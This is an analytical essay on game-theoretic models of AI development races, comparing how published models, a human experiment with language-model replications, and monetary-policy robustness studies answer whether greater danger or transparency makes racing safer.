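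A second cutoff comes from the case where the rival will race regardless of what the leader does. By pacing on the threshold for a moment, the leader avoids the hazard λ but gives up capability growth worth (1 − *g*)α. If λ is larger than (1 − *g*)α, the leader gains by slowing down even though its rival won't.

| Hazard | Markov-perfect equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing from a tie on the threshold is not |
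| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

When the hazard grows with distance from the threshold, the same cutoffs apply to an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Pacing forever is worth 0.40 to each firm and racing forever 0.345, so both prefer to pace. But a leader gets only 0.340 if it waits for its rival and the rival keeps racing, so a leader that expects this races from the start. The middle region therefore has the same problem as the two-country game, and better estimates of the hazard would not solve it unless they moved the effective hazard past a cutoff.

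Subgame-perfect equilibria also allow strategies that depend on the whole history, such as a grim trigger. Fudenberg and Koh show that even with the threat of endless racing, permanent pacing requires the hazard to reach the lower cutoff, because either firm can always secure the value of racing for itself.

The set of other possible outcomes changes. In part of the middle region, the firms take turns making risky advances in some subgame-perfect equilibria, and both earn more than they would by pacing. An analyst who looked only at the racing and pacing equilibria would miss this form of cooperation, which makes a disaster more likely than pacing does.

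In the low-hazard region, racing is the only subgame-perfect outcome from a tie on the threshold if firms also discount the future heavily enough. For the example's values of α and β, the sum of the discount rate and effective hazard must exceed 5. The discount rate is 3 and the low-hazard region ends at 0.5, so the sum is at most 3.5 and the theorem does not rule out other outcomes. Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper bound on the probability of disaster by any given date, which holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium when *r* > α and safety advances at more than half of full speed. Such a bound is useful in an ensemble because the analyst doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the firms will play.

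They then let firms hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. In the middle region, pacing survives only if this lag is short enough. With the example's values and a constant hazard of 0.9, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.61, during which a firm at full speed would advance its capability by the same amount. With a longer lag, a firm could build too large a lead before its rival noticed.

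### How far racers go, and whom they trust

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model a race in which a firm that stops can never restart, and they bound how far the leading technology gets in any equilibrium. A firm wants to continue while the proportional gain in profit from advancing exceeds the hazard. The leading technology gets at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never left the start, and no further than the point at which a firm would stop even if it wrongly believed that its rival was about to stop.

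The upper bound holds because a firm left racing alone at that point would choose to stop. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms compete for shares of a prize that grows with technology. With values from the middle of the range they plot, the bounds are 1.9 and 3.5. In another, where better technology lowers production costs, the bounds are 0.51 and 0.59, so which equilibrium the firms play hardly matters.

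This reasoning depends on firms seeing each other stop. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that news of a firm stopping reaches its rival after a random delay. They use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which players do what is best given beliefs they update from what they observe. In their numerical example, the hazard is high enough that firms who could see each other would stop at once. Per unit of current profit, stopping together is worth 10, racing forever 1.18, and stopping while the rival races on forever 0.74. If the average delay exceeds 15 time units, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, although stopping together remains one. With shorter delays, the firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each may hold out in the hope that the other will stop first.

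Finally, each firm worries that its rival may be a type that never stops. With an average delay of 2 time units, the example has these zones:

| Chance that the rival is rational | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 8.7 per cent | No firm ever stops |
| 8.7 to 17.4 per cent | Rational firms stop at once, or no firm ever stops |
| Above 17.4 per cent | Rational firms can stop at once, and the chance that two of them race forever has an upper limit |

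That upper limit falls quickly as trust grows. If each firm thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its rival is rational, the probability that two rational firms race forever is at most 4.4 per cent.

Faster news can undermine an agreement to stop. When firms think there is about an 8 per cent chance that their rival is rational, stopping at once is an equilibrium if news takes 2.5 time units on average to arrive, but not if it takes 2. With the faster news, each firm would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. A firm is willing to stop first only when the average delay falls below about 0.56 time units.

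### Uncertainty about how a rival reasons

Adversarial risk analysis, a method for advising one side in a conflict, allows for many departures from equilibrium besides a rival that never stops. *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* (Banks, Gallego and colleagues, 2020) divides the adviser's uncertainty into three parts. Aleatory uncertainty is about what will happen once everyone has chosen. Epistemic uncertainty is about the opponent's goals, beliefs and resources. Concept uncertainty is about how the opponent decides, whether by looking for an equilibrium, thinking one or two steps ahead, or following some rule of thumb.

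*Augmented Probability Simulation Methods for Non-cooperative Games* (Ekin, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) includes a security example that helps to separate epistemic uncertainty from concept uncertainty. A company picks one of ten levels of protection, numbered 0 to 9, and a hacker sees the choice before deciding whether to attack. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the company picks level 8, the cheapest level that deters an attack. This assumes that the company knows how much the hacker likes risk. If the hacker's risk parameter were 1.2 instead of 1, the hacker would attack at level 8 too, and the company should pick level 9. The company's uncertainty about this parameter is epistemic, while uncertainty about whether the hacker weighs costs and benefits at all is concept uncertainty.

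In the two-country game, an adviser to one country would assign probabilities to the ways the other might reason. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival keeps to a pact out of habit and a 30 per cent chance that it reasons at level 1 and races. Restraint is then worth 2.8 on average and racing 2.7, so the adviser recommends restraint. If the chance of a level-1 rival is 40 per cent, racing is better, by 2.6 to 2.4. The adviser never has to decide which equilibrium is correct, but still has to obtain the probabilities, and Banks and colleagues acknowledge that all these methods take significant effort. They cite evidence that people rarely reason beyond level 2, which reduces the number of possibilities to consider.

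Data on past behaviour may not show which solution concept is right. *Discerning Solution Concepts* (Kashaev and Salcedo, 2019) gives an example in which two firms decide whether to enter a market that may be profitable for only one of them. Under one concept, the firms play a Nash equilibrium and the more profitable firm enters. Under the other, a firm that can't tell what its rival will do stays out for fear of a loss. Both concepts can fit exactly the same pattern of entry across markets if the researcher infers a different value for having a market to oneself under each.

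They then consider a subsidy for the first firm if it enters a market without the second. The subsidy always reduces the number of markets that nobody serves under Nash equilibrium, but it can increase that number under the cautious rule. In some markets, the second firm had entered because it knew the first would stay out. With the subsidy, the first firm might enter, so neither firm is sure what the other will do and both stay out. An analyst with perfect data on entry could therefore choose the wrong concept and recommend a policy that backfires.

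Kashaev and Salcedo also show that researchers can tell such concepts apart if they observe a factor that varies widely and changes one firm's profits without otherwise affecting how the firms behave. In studies of airlines, this factor might be the distance between a market and a carrier's existing network. No such data exist for AI races, so the best available evidence comes from experiments.

### What people and language models did

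*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which 340 people completed an online race in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and also paid more immediately. After five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who were level split it. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The risk of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

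An average race under these rules lasts nine rounds. If both players stick to one choice throughout, their expected earnings are as follows:

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against safe | Safe against unsafe | Both unsafe | Risk-dominant choice | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 | Unsafe | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 | Unsafe | 56% |
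| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 | Safe | 56% |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. The versions at 60 and 90 per cent are stag hunts, like the two-country game. Risk dominance favours Unsafe at 60 per cent and Safe at 90, but participants behaved almost identically in both. The experimenters had predicted that people would be safer at 90 per cent, and the data didn't support this.

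The table leaves out the least risky way to beat a rival who is always safe, which is to choose Unsafe just once. A player who does this finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, with a setback risk of only about 12 per cent even in the most dangerous version. Safety is therefore stable only if players respond to each other. The experimenters' evolutionary model includes two strategies that respond to the rival, Han and colleagues' conditionally safe one and a variant of it that begins with Unsafe. When imitators in the model respond strongly to payoffs, it predicts 99, 98 and 2 per cent Unsafe choices in the three versions. It fits the participants' choices far better when imitators respond so weakly that they have only a 55 per cent chance of adopting a strategy that earns 20 units more than their own. This favours rules that allow for plenty of error, though it doesn't show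 whether the errors follow quantal response or some other pattern.

The evidence for particular rules is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. In the preregistered regression, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual significance threshold. Being ahead made Unsafe choices less likely after a round in which both players were safe, but this was significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour.

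Language models played the same game in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average at 54 per cent, but similar averages can come from different behaviour. The researchers sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while every sequence from Claude Opus 5 fell into just two of them.

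Small changes to the prompt also mattered. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, but a prompt that gave it a risk-seeking character reversed this pattern. When the researchers tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small and older model, understood the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent. More capable models may do much better, but a modeller should check this before treating their moves as a strategy. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds that researchers can cheaply try huge numbers of prompts, models and settings, so they may report a chance result as a regularity unless they commit to a design in advance.

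These experiments support including a noisy rule that responds to the rival's last move, and trying a version that also responds to being behind. They don't justify dropping equilibrium concepts, because the participants were in a very different position from governments. They were anonymous, played for a few pounds and risked only their own earnings. Governments have advisers, months to think and ways to talk to each other, and their choices could harm everyone. The rules observed in language models belong in an ensemble if such models will make or shape the decisions, and even then only for the model and prompt tested.

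### Is a theory of rational choice a random quantity?

A game theorist might object that it makes no sense to draw the solution concept at random. On this view, Nash equilibrium is a standard of consistent reasoning, not a fact about the world like the price of a chip, so it has no true value for an analyst to be uncertain about.

The objection is sound when the analyst is advising a country on its own choice. Banks and colleagues assume throughout that the client maximises expected utility, and they put probabilities only on how the opponent decides. But when the analyst is predicting a race, how each government will decide is an open empirical question, and the analyst can be uncertain about the answer without doubting any theorem.

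The objection does expose a common mistake, which is to list Nash equilibrium, subgame perfection, risk dominance and level-1 reasoning together as if they were the same kind of rule. Every Markov-perfect equilibrium is also subgame-perfect, and every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so these are stricter and looser versions of one idea. Risk dominance only selects among Nash equilibria, so it belongs with the selection rules applied after the run, not in the switch for how players reason.

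The analyst also has to decide whether to draw one rule for both countries or a separate rule for each. Suppose that in the two-country game 60 per cent of countries show restraint because they expect others to, and 40 per cent always race. With one shared draw, both countries show restraint in 60 per cent of runs. With separate draws, both do so in only 36 per cent of runs, and in 48 per cent one country shows restraint while the other races. That last outcome is not a pure-strategy equilibrium, but it is the worst one for the country that shows restraint.

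If the countries know these percentages too, mutual restraint disappears. Even if every willing country restrained, restraint would be worth 2.4 on average and racing 2.6, so the willing countries would race. Mutual restraint could return only if the willing share were at least two-thirds. Sampling rules from outside the game assumes that the players don't share the analyst's doubts. Where they probably do, the analyst should also run a version in which the players have those doubts, as Fudenberg and Koh do with rivals that may never stop.

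## The case for comparing structures: does greater danger restrain racers?

Varying the numbers in a single model can make a conclusion look more robust than it is. The university analyst in the first section varied every number and always found that a worse disaster would not make the pact hold. Thousands more runs would have given the same result, because the model's structure allows no other. The main argument for comparing structures is that a parameter sweep shows how the size of an effect varies, but an assumption that the sweep leaves unchanged may determine the effect's direction.

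A government often most needs to know the direction of an effect, such as whether greater danger restrains racers. Publicising the dangers of AI could slow a race if leaders who expect a worse catastrophe hold back. If they don't, the effort is wasted, and in some models it speeds the race up.

### How the cost of ruin cancels

Tan models two states that each want to be first to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost *I*. With probability π the system is safe and worth *V*, of which the other state gets a share *S*. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each state *D*. The expected payoffs are:

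- Deploying first: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Coming second: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

The value *V* changes over time, and a state deploys once it would rather be first than second. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, appears in both payoffs, so it cancels when we set them equal. The deployment threshold is therefore *V* = *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), which does not contain *D*.

Suppose *I* = 1, π = 0.5 and the loser gets nothing, so the threshold is 2. If *V* has reached 8, the payoffs are:

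| | *D* = 2 | *D* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy first** | 2 | −2 |
| **Come second** | −1 | −5 |
| **Nobody deploys** | 0 | 0 |

In both columns, coming first is worth 3 more than coming second. At *D* = 10 both states would prefer that nobody deployed, but each compares deploying only with coming second, so one of them deploys.

A state with no rival would compare deploying with doing nothing, and would deploy only if *V* exceeded (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/((1 − *S*)π), which is 2 + *D* in the example. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state inside it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The region runs from 2 to 4 when *D* is 2, and from 2 to 12 when *D* is 10. Raising *D* doesn't make the states deploy at a lower *V*, but it widens the range in which they deploy at an expected loss.

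The probability of catastrophe affects the states' behavior differently from its size. If the chance of a safe system falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the threshold rises from 2 to 4, so the states wait longer. They wait because they are less likely to get the prize, rather than because they fear the disaster, and the effect disappears if deploying costs nothing.

This matters for Tan's prediction that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster, would not slow the race. The formula supports the prediction if the warning shot changes only how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. If the warning shot also convinced leaders that their systems were less likely to be safe, the threshold would rise.

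Tan considers two remedies: sharing the prize, and imposing a liability only on the state that deploys, so that it does not cancel out of that state's decision. In the example with *D* = 10, a planner who counted the harm to both states would deploy only when *V* exceeded 22. Either a liability of 20, twice the harm from ruin, or giving the loser about 45 per cent of the prize would raise the states' own threshold to that level. Tan accepts that nobody could post a deposit worth twice the harm from a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold.

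### What happens if a state waits

The cancellation depends on what a state expects to happen if it holds back. Suppose it thinks its rival will then deploy with probability ρ, and that otherwise nobody will. If the loser gets nothing, the threshold becomes (*I* + (1 − ρ)(1 − π)*D*)/π:

| Chance that the rival deploys if you wait | Threshold at *D* = 2 | Threshold at *D* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 2 |
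| 90% | 2.2 | 3 |
| 50% | 3 | 7 |
| 0% | 4 | 12 |

The first row represents Tan's race. The last row has the same formula as Tan's account of nuclear deterrence. In that account, a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war makes the state less willing to strike.

The cancellation also requires the two states' systems to be equally safe. Tan considers a state that trusts its own system more than its rival's. If it puts its own system's chance of being safe at 0.5 and its rival's at 0.4, its threshold falls from 1.6 to zero as *D* rises from 2 to 10. A worse catastrophe makes it deploy sooner, because it thinks letting the rival go first would make the catastrophe more likely. If it thought the rival's system was safer, at 0.6, the same increase in *D* would raise its threshold from 2.4 to 4.

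In all these cases, a larger loss from disaster restrains a player if holding back lowers the chance of disaster, given what the player expects its rival to do. The larger loss has no effect if holding back leaves that chance unchanged, and it speeds the player up if holding back raises the chance. This rule applies to any player that maximises its expected payoff and suffers the same loss whoever causes the disaster.

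The rule also shows that when the possible loss is enormous, Tan's result depends on tiny differences in probability. With *D* = 1,000, a 1 per cent chance that the rival would hold back is enough to raise the threshold from 2 to 12. But if the rival is certain to deploy and its system is one percentage point less safe, the state deploys however little the prize is worth.

Tan attributes the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues to timing. One way to check this is to keep Tan's payoffs but let the two states choose at the same moment. Suppose that if both try to deploy, each has an even chance of being first, and only the first pays *I*. With *V* = 8 and *D* = 10:

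| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Wait** | 0, 0 | −5, −2 |
| **Deploy** | −2, −5 | −3.5, −3.5 |

This is a stag hunt, and both states waiting is an equilibrium. In general, with these payoffs, a pact to wait can hold whenever *V* lies in Tan's suicide region, so a larger *D* widens the range in which restraint is possible. Tan's paper and the one by Abraham and colleagues describe different columns of much the same table. In the right-hand column, where the rival goes ahead, the cost of disaster cancels out in both models.

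Timing can still give a reason to expect the right-hand column. If *V* keeps growing, it will eventually pass 12, where deploying is worthwhile even for a state with no rival. Each state can foresee this and would rather deploy just before its rival than come second. The same reasoning applies at every earlier moment, back to when *V* reaches the threshold of 2. This argument is much weaker if *V* may never reach 12, and it fails if the states can bind themselves not to deploy.

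### When a pause can win the race

In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, enough danger makes restraint certain, which never happens in Abraham and colleagues' one-shot game. Racing makes a state faster than a pausing rival, but brings the 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. For two evenly matched states, with a winner-takes-all prize and the more decisive of the two contests that Roussel and colleagues plot, their formulas give:

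| | Your chance of winning | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **Both pause** | 50% | 0 |
| **You race, rival pauses** | 82% | 12.3% |
| **You pause, rival races** | 18% | 12.3% |
| **Both race** | 50% | 15% |

The loss from a catastrophe, *C*, is measured in units of the value of a safe win. If the rival pauses, racing adds 12.3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, and pausing is better once *C* exceeds 1.59. If the rival races, racing adds only 2.7 points, so pausing is better only once *C* exceeds 8.86. Below 1.59, both states race. Between the thresholds there are two equilibria, one in which both states pause and one in which both race. Above 8.86, each state pauses whatever the other does.

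The upper threshold exists only because a state that "pauses" in this model can still finish first. If pausing meant giving up on superintelligence, the chance of catastrophe would be 15 per cent whether or not a state joined its rival in racing. The harm from a catastrophe would then cancel out of the choice between racing and pausing, as it does in Tan's model, and racing would always remain an equilibrium. The upper threshold therefore does not apply to a moratorium that is a complete stop.

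In this model too, making a catastrophe more likely has a different effect from making it worse. States gain speed in proportion to the safety they give up, so if racing carried a 30 per cent risk instead of 15, it would also be faster. A joint pause could then hold at any *C* above 0.58, but pausing would be the best response to a racing rival only above 21.3. The extra risk therefore makes a joint pause possible at *C* = 1, but at *C* = 10 it brings back the danger that both states will race. If racing became riskier without becoming faster, the two thresholds would fall to 0.29 and 3.1.

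The result changes again when one state has a lead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both states chose the same policy. Both race when *C* is below 1.35, and both pause when it is above 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because that is its only real chance of winning. The risk of catastrophe is then 5.7 per cent, compared with 15 per cent when both race.

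Roussel and colleagues think the perceived harm from losing control of AI is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. They cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls, the US executive order on AI of October 2023 and the Bletchley summit the following month. Tan points out that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025, while experts were warning of extinction, and treats this as consistent with the cancellation result. We can't tell from these events which model is right, because leaders may have come to expect both a bigger prize and a bigger danger, and a race could then accelerate even if danger does restrain it.

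### Danger as a probability

In Han and colleagues' evolutionary model, a team can lose only what it has earned, so an analyst can raise the probability of the loss but not its size. The rule above explains why a higher risk of setbacks favours safety when the prize is near, since a safe team avoids its own setbacks whatever its rival does. Participants in the laboratory version of the race responded only weakly to the level of risk.

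Fudenberg and Koh's two papers differ in what a firm achieves by holding back alone. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that pauses makes disaster less likely, at least until its rival catches up, which is why a high enough hazard rules out racing. Fudenberg and Koh add that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society, so a larger loss also favours restraint.

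In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops alone does not reduce the hazard, because its rival is still advancing. Fudenberg and Koh find that a firm prefers to continue regardless of what its rival does when the risk is low, but when the risk is high, it prefers to stop only if its rival stops too. In this model, greater danger turns the race into a coordination problem, which the firms may or may not solve.

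### When safer technology causes more disasters

Even if danger restrains racers, a more dangerous technology need not cause more disasters. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two rivals that learn about a technology over time. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and may move up a level in every period. A rival can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Deploying the more powerful version makes it more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both. At level 3, a rival has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster.

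In one example, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, and enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. The weaker version always carries a 5 per cent risk of disaster. When the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 per cent, neither player deploys anything while the laggard is behind, and if it catches up, both deploy the weaker version. When that risk is below about 17 per cent, both always deploy the most powerful version they can. If engineers reduce the most powerful version's risk from 21 to 16 per cent, two players at level 2 will therefore switch from a deployment with a 5 per cent risk to one with a 16 per cent risk.

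Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. Once the players always deploy the most powerful version, they can't become any more reckless, so further safety improvements reduce the total risk. Bitter enemies reach this point while the technology is still quite dangerous. Safety research is therefore more likely to backfire between moderate rivals, who would otherwise have been careful.

A close race can also be safer or more dangerous than one with a clear leader. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance of winning even by cutting corners, the laggard waits, and the danger grows if it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful once it is level. The moratorium model also allows both outcomes. At *C* = 3, evenly matched states may both pause, with a risk of 0 per cent, or both race, with a risk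 of 15 per cent. With the lead described above, the risk is 5.7 per cent.

In Stafford and colleagues' model, increasing the loss from a disaster never makes disaster more likely. They set this loss at 1 and measure enmity relative to it, so doubling the loss has the same effect as halving enmity, which either lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged. Raising the chance of disaster on each deployment, however, can raise or lower the total risk. These results describe the safest equilibrium when there are several, so real rivals could face a higher risk.

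### The answers side by side

The models answer the question as follows:

| Model | Does holding back lower the chance of disaster? | Effect of a worse disaster | Effect of a likelier disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan, equally safe systems | No, because the rival deploys anyway | None on when states deploy | States deploy later |
| Tan, each state trusts its own system more | No, it raises the chance | States deploy sooner | Later if their own system is riskier, sooner if the rival's is |
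| Abraham and colleagues, one-shot game | Only if the rival holds back too | Restraint becomes possible | The same, since *c* combines size and probability |
| Roussel and colleagues | Yes, because a pausing state may still win | A joint pause becomes possible, then certain | A joint pause needs a smaller loss to be possible but a larger one to be certain |
| Han and colleagues, near prize | Yes, for the team's own setbacks | The loss cannot exceed earnings | Safe conduct spreads |
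| Fudenberg and Koh, firms can resume | Yes, if the leader pauses | Pacing is easier to sustain | Pacing becomes possible, then racing stops being an equilibrium |
| Fudenberg and Koh, stopping is final | Only if the rival stops too | The loss cannot exceed future profits | Firms want to stop if their rival will |
| Stafford and colleagues | Yes, if a player learns more before the rival deploys | Total risk falls or stays the same | Total risk can rise or fall |

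In most of the models, greater danger favours restraint, but counting models would be a poor way to settle whether it does so in reality. The second column of the table predicts the effect of a worse disaster quite well, and the correct entry for that column depends on real governments and companies. An analyst would have to find out whether a rival would deploy if its competitor waited, and whether a developer that slowed down could still finish first.

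### A precedent from monetary policy

Central banks face a similar problem, and economists have measured how much worse a policy performs when it is chosen with the wrong model. In *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003) used five models of the American economy. For each model, they found the best rule for setting interest rates in response to inflation and the output gap, which is how far output is from its normal level. Then they tested each rule in the other four models.

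For each economy, the table shows how much worse each rule did than the best simple rule that moved interest rates no more sharply. A rule did worse if inflation and output swung more, with output swings counting a third as much as inflation swings.

| Rule tuned to | Small stylised model | Fuhrer-Moore model | Federal Reserve Board model | Monetary Studies Research model | Taylor's multicountry model |
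|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small stylised model** | – | 174% | 33% | 5% | 14% |
| **Fuhrer-Moore** | 831% | – | 5% | 27% | 12% |
| **Federal Reserve Board** | 85% | 6% | – | 2% | 2% |
| **Monetary Studies Research** | 81% | 27% | 0% | – | 5% |
| **Taylor's multicountry** | 10% | 22% | 17% | 20% | – |
| **All five on average** | 19% | 9% | 9% | 15% | 1% |

A central bank that trusted the Fuhrer-Moore model, in which inflation and output change slowly, would have chosen a disastrous rule for the small stylised economy. The bank would have had little warning from past data, because economists had fitted the four larger models to essentially the same American data, and all four reproduced the persistence of inflation and output almost entirely within the margin of error. The rule in the last row, which minimises the average loss over all five models, was never more than 19 per cent worse than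 the benchmark.

Such a compromise is not always available. When Levin and colleagues assumed that the central bank cared only about inflation, the averaged rule did 139 per cent worse than the benchmark in the small stylised model.

The experiment shows that structure can matter greatly for policy, but it doesn't compare structure with parameters, because nobody varied the parameters within each model. Levin, Onatski and colleagues (2005) come closer to that comparison in *Monetary Policy Under Uncertainty in Micro-Founded Macroeconometric Models*. They found that a simple rule for stabilising wages worked well across a range of parameter values, but the best policy depended heavily on how the model described wage contracts, so varying only the parameters would have made the simple rule look safer than it was.

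How much structure matters also depends on how closely a policy is tailored to one model. Levin, Wieland and Williams, in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, found that simple rules from one model were nearly as good as the best available in three others, while more complicated rules usually did badly outside the model they came from. If the same is true of AI races, a treaty with finely calibrated penalties needs testing in several structures more than a simple treaty does. But race models lack the shared measure of success and decades of data that monetary models have, so the monetary results can't be used to estimate how harmful a mistake about AI would be.

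### Could a careful reader have found this?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still see no need for an ensemble. Tan read the RAND paper and described the disagreement in a paragraph. The rule about holding back can be found by comparing two payoffs in a few lines of algebra, without sampling 54 structures.

The calculations added to what the papers report. Tan attributed the difference to timing, but changing the order of moves while keeping Tan's payoffs showed that the rival's expected response was the more basic difference. Roussel and colleagues do not discuss how a riskier race could make a pause easier to sustain but harder to guarantee, and that result appeared only when the risk in their formulas changed from 15 to 30 per cent. But the first calculation changed one assumption in a small game, and the second was an ordinary parameter sweep, so a reader with the papers and a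 calculator could have found the same split on this question without running an ensemble.

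## The case for one general model: does transparency make a race safer?

Race models that can be compared with a calculator might also be merged. If two models differ only in how reliably the stronger team wins, a modeller can add a parameter for that reliability, making both models special cases of a third. Modellers call this nesting. Its supporters think that structural differences can often be expressed as parameters. If they are right, varying the parameters of one sufficiently general model would replace an ensemble, and nobody would have to decide how much weight to give each model.

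### Turning structure into a number

The idea comes from statistics. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, criticises analysts who search their data for the best model structure and then proceed as if they had known it all along. This makes their forecasts too confident. Draper recommends starting from that structure and expanding it where it is most in doubt.

One of Draper's examples uses Charles Darwin's measurements of cross-fertilised and self-fertilised plants. The statistician Ronald Fisher had analysed the differences in height by assuming that they followed a bell curve. In 1962 Box and Tiao replaced the bell curve with a family of symmetric curves that has a shape parameter. A value of 0 gives the bell curve, 1 gives a sharper peak and fatter tails, and values near −1 give a flat curve. This turned Fisher's structural assumption into one value of a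 parameter, so Box and Tiao could average over the others. John Pratt, commenting on Draper's paper, wrote that structural uncertainty of this kind differs from parametric uncertainty "only in analytical form, not in kind or principle".

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, apply the same reasoning to rival theories of voting. Voters might prefer the candidate whose position is closest to their own, or the one who leans most clearly towards their side. Gelman and Shalizi would build a model in which voters care about both, rather than assign 40 per cent of their belief to one theory and 60 per cent to the other. The combined model could be right even if each of the original theories is wrong.

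Averaging over separate models also has a technical problem. Gelman (2011), in *Difficulties with Bayesian model averaging*, points out that a model's probability can depend heavily on how wide a range the analyst allowed for a parameter in advance. Making a very wide range ten times wider barely changes any estimate within the model but can make the model itself look ten times less probable.

### A contest that the better team can lose

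The best example of nesting in the AI literature starts from Armstrong and colleagues' contest, in which the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the random capabilities, the safety levels and the enmity, with two teams. But they let luck play a part. If one team's performance, its capability minus its safety level, is ahead of the other's by *d*, it wins with probability

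1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)).

This is a logistic contest success function, and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 has these effects:

| Decisiveness, *m* | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 50 | 99.995% |

At *m* = 0, every competitor is equally likely to win the race. As *m* grows, the model approaches the older contest, so the older contest is a special case of this model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works, and high when a new technology refines an existing one.

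When two teams know they are level, the safety they choose depends on *m*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by *m*ε/4. Winning instead of an equally careful rival raises its payoff by the safety level times the enmity, *e*. The cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2, because it would have won half the time anyway and those wins are now less safe. The teams choose the safety level at which the gain and loss are equal, 2/(*me*), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With an enmity of 0.9, they choose full safety at *m* = 1, 0.44 at *m* = 5 and 0.04 at *m* = 50.

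Emery-Xu and colleagues also relax a second structural assumption of the older contest, that only the winner can cause a disaster. They add a parameter for the winner's share of overall safety, which runs from 1, the older assumption, down to 0.5, where both teams' safety counts equally. When neither team knows its own or its rival's capability and enmity is 0.9, moving from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chosen safety level by up to 45 per cent, because each team bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness.

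### Close rivals and distant ones

Revealing capabilities has two opposing effects in this model. Teams may discover that they are close, and then cut corners to get ahead. Or they may discover that they are far apart, and compete less. Solving the public-information case for an enmity of 0.9 gives these risks of disaster:

| Known gap in capability | *m* = 1 | *m* = 5 | *m* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
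| 0 | 0% | 56% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 41% | 51% |
| 1 | 0% | 10% | 0.2% |

A wide gap makes the race safer mainly because the leader can take full precautions. At *m* = 5, a team that is 1 behind chooses less safety than a team that is level (0.34 instead of 0.44), but it wins only 16 per cent of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then compare public information with private information, where each team knows only its own capability. They conclude that public information is more dangerous only when decisiveness is high. With a maximum capability μ of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, they find that which of the two is more dangerous changes at *m* = 6.

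They explain this by the source of the danger in each case. With public information, it comes mostly from close rivals, because a small cut in safety can determine which of them wins a highly decisive race. As *m* falls, a small cut helps much less, so these rivals quickly become more careful. With private information, the danger comes from weak teams that gamble and happen to win. The gap between winner and loser is typically wider, so a modest fall in *m* hardly changes any team's chances, and the teams become careful more slowly.

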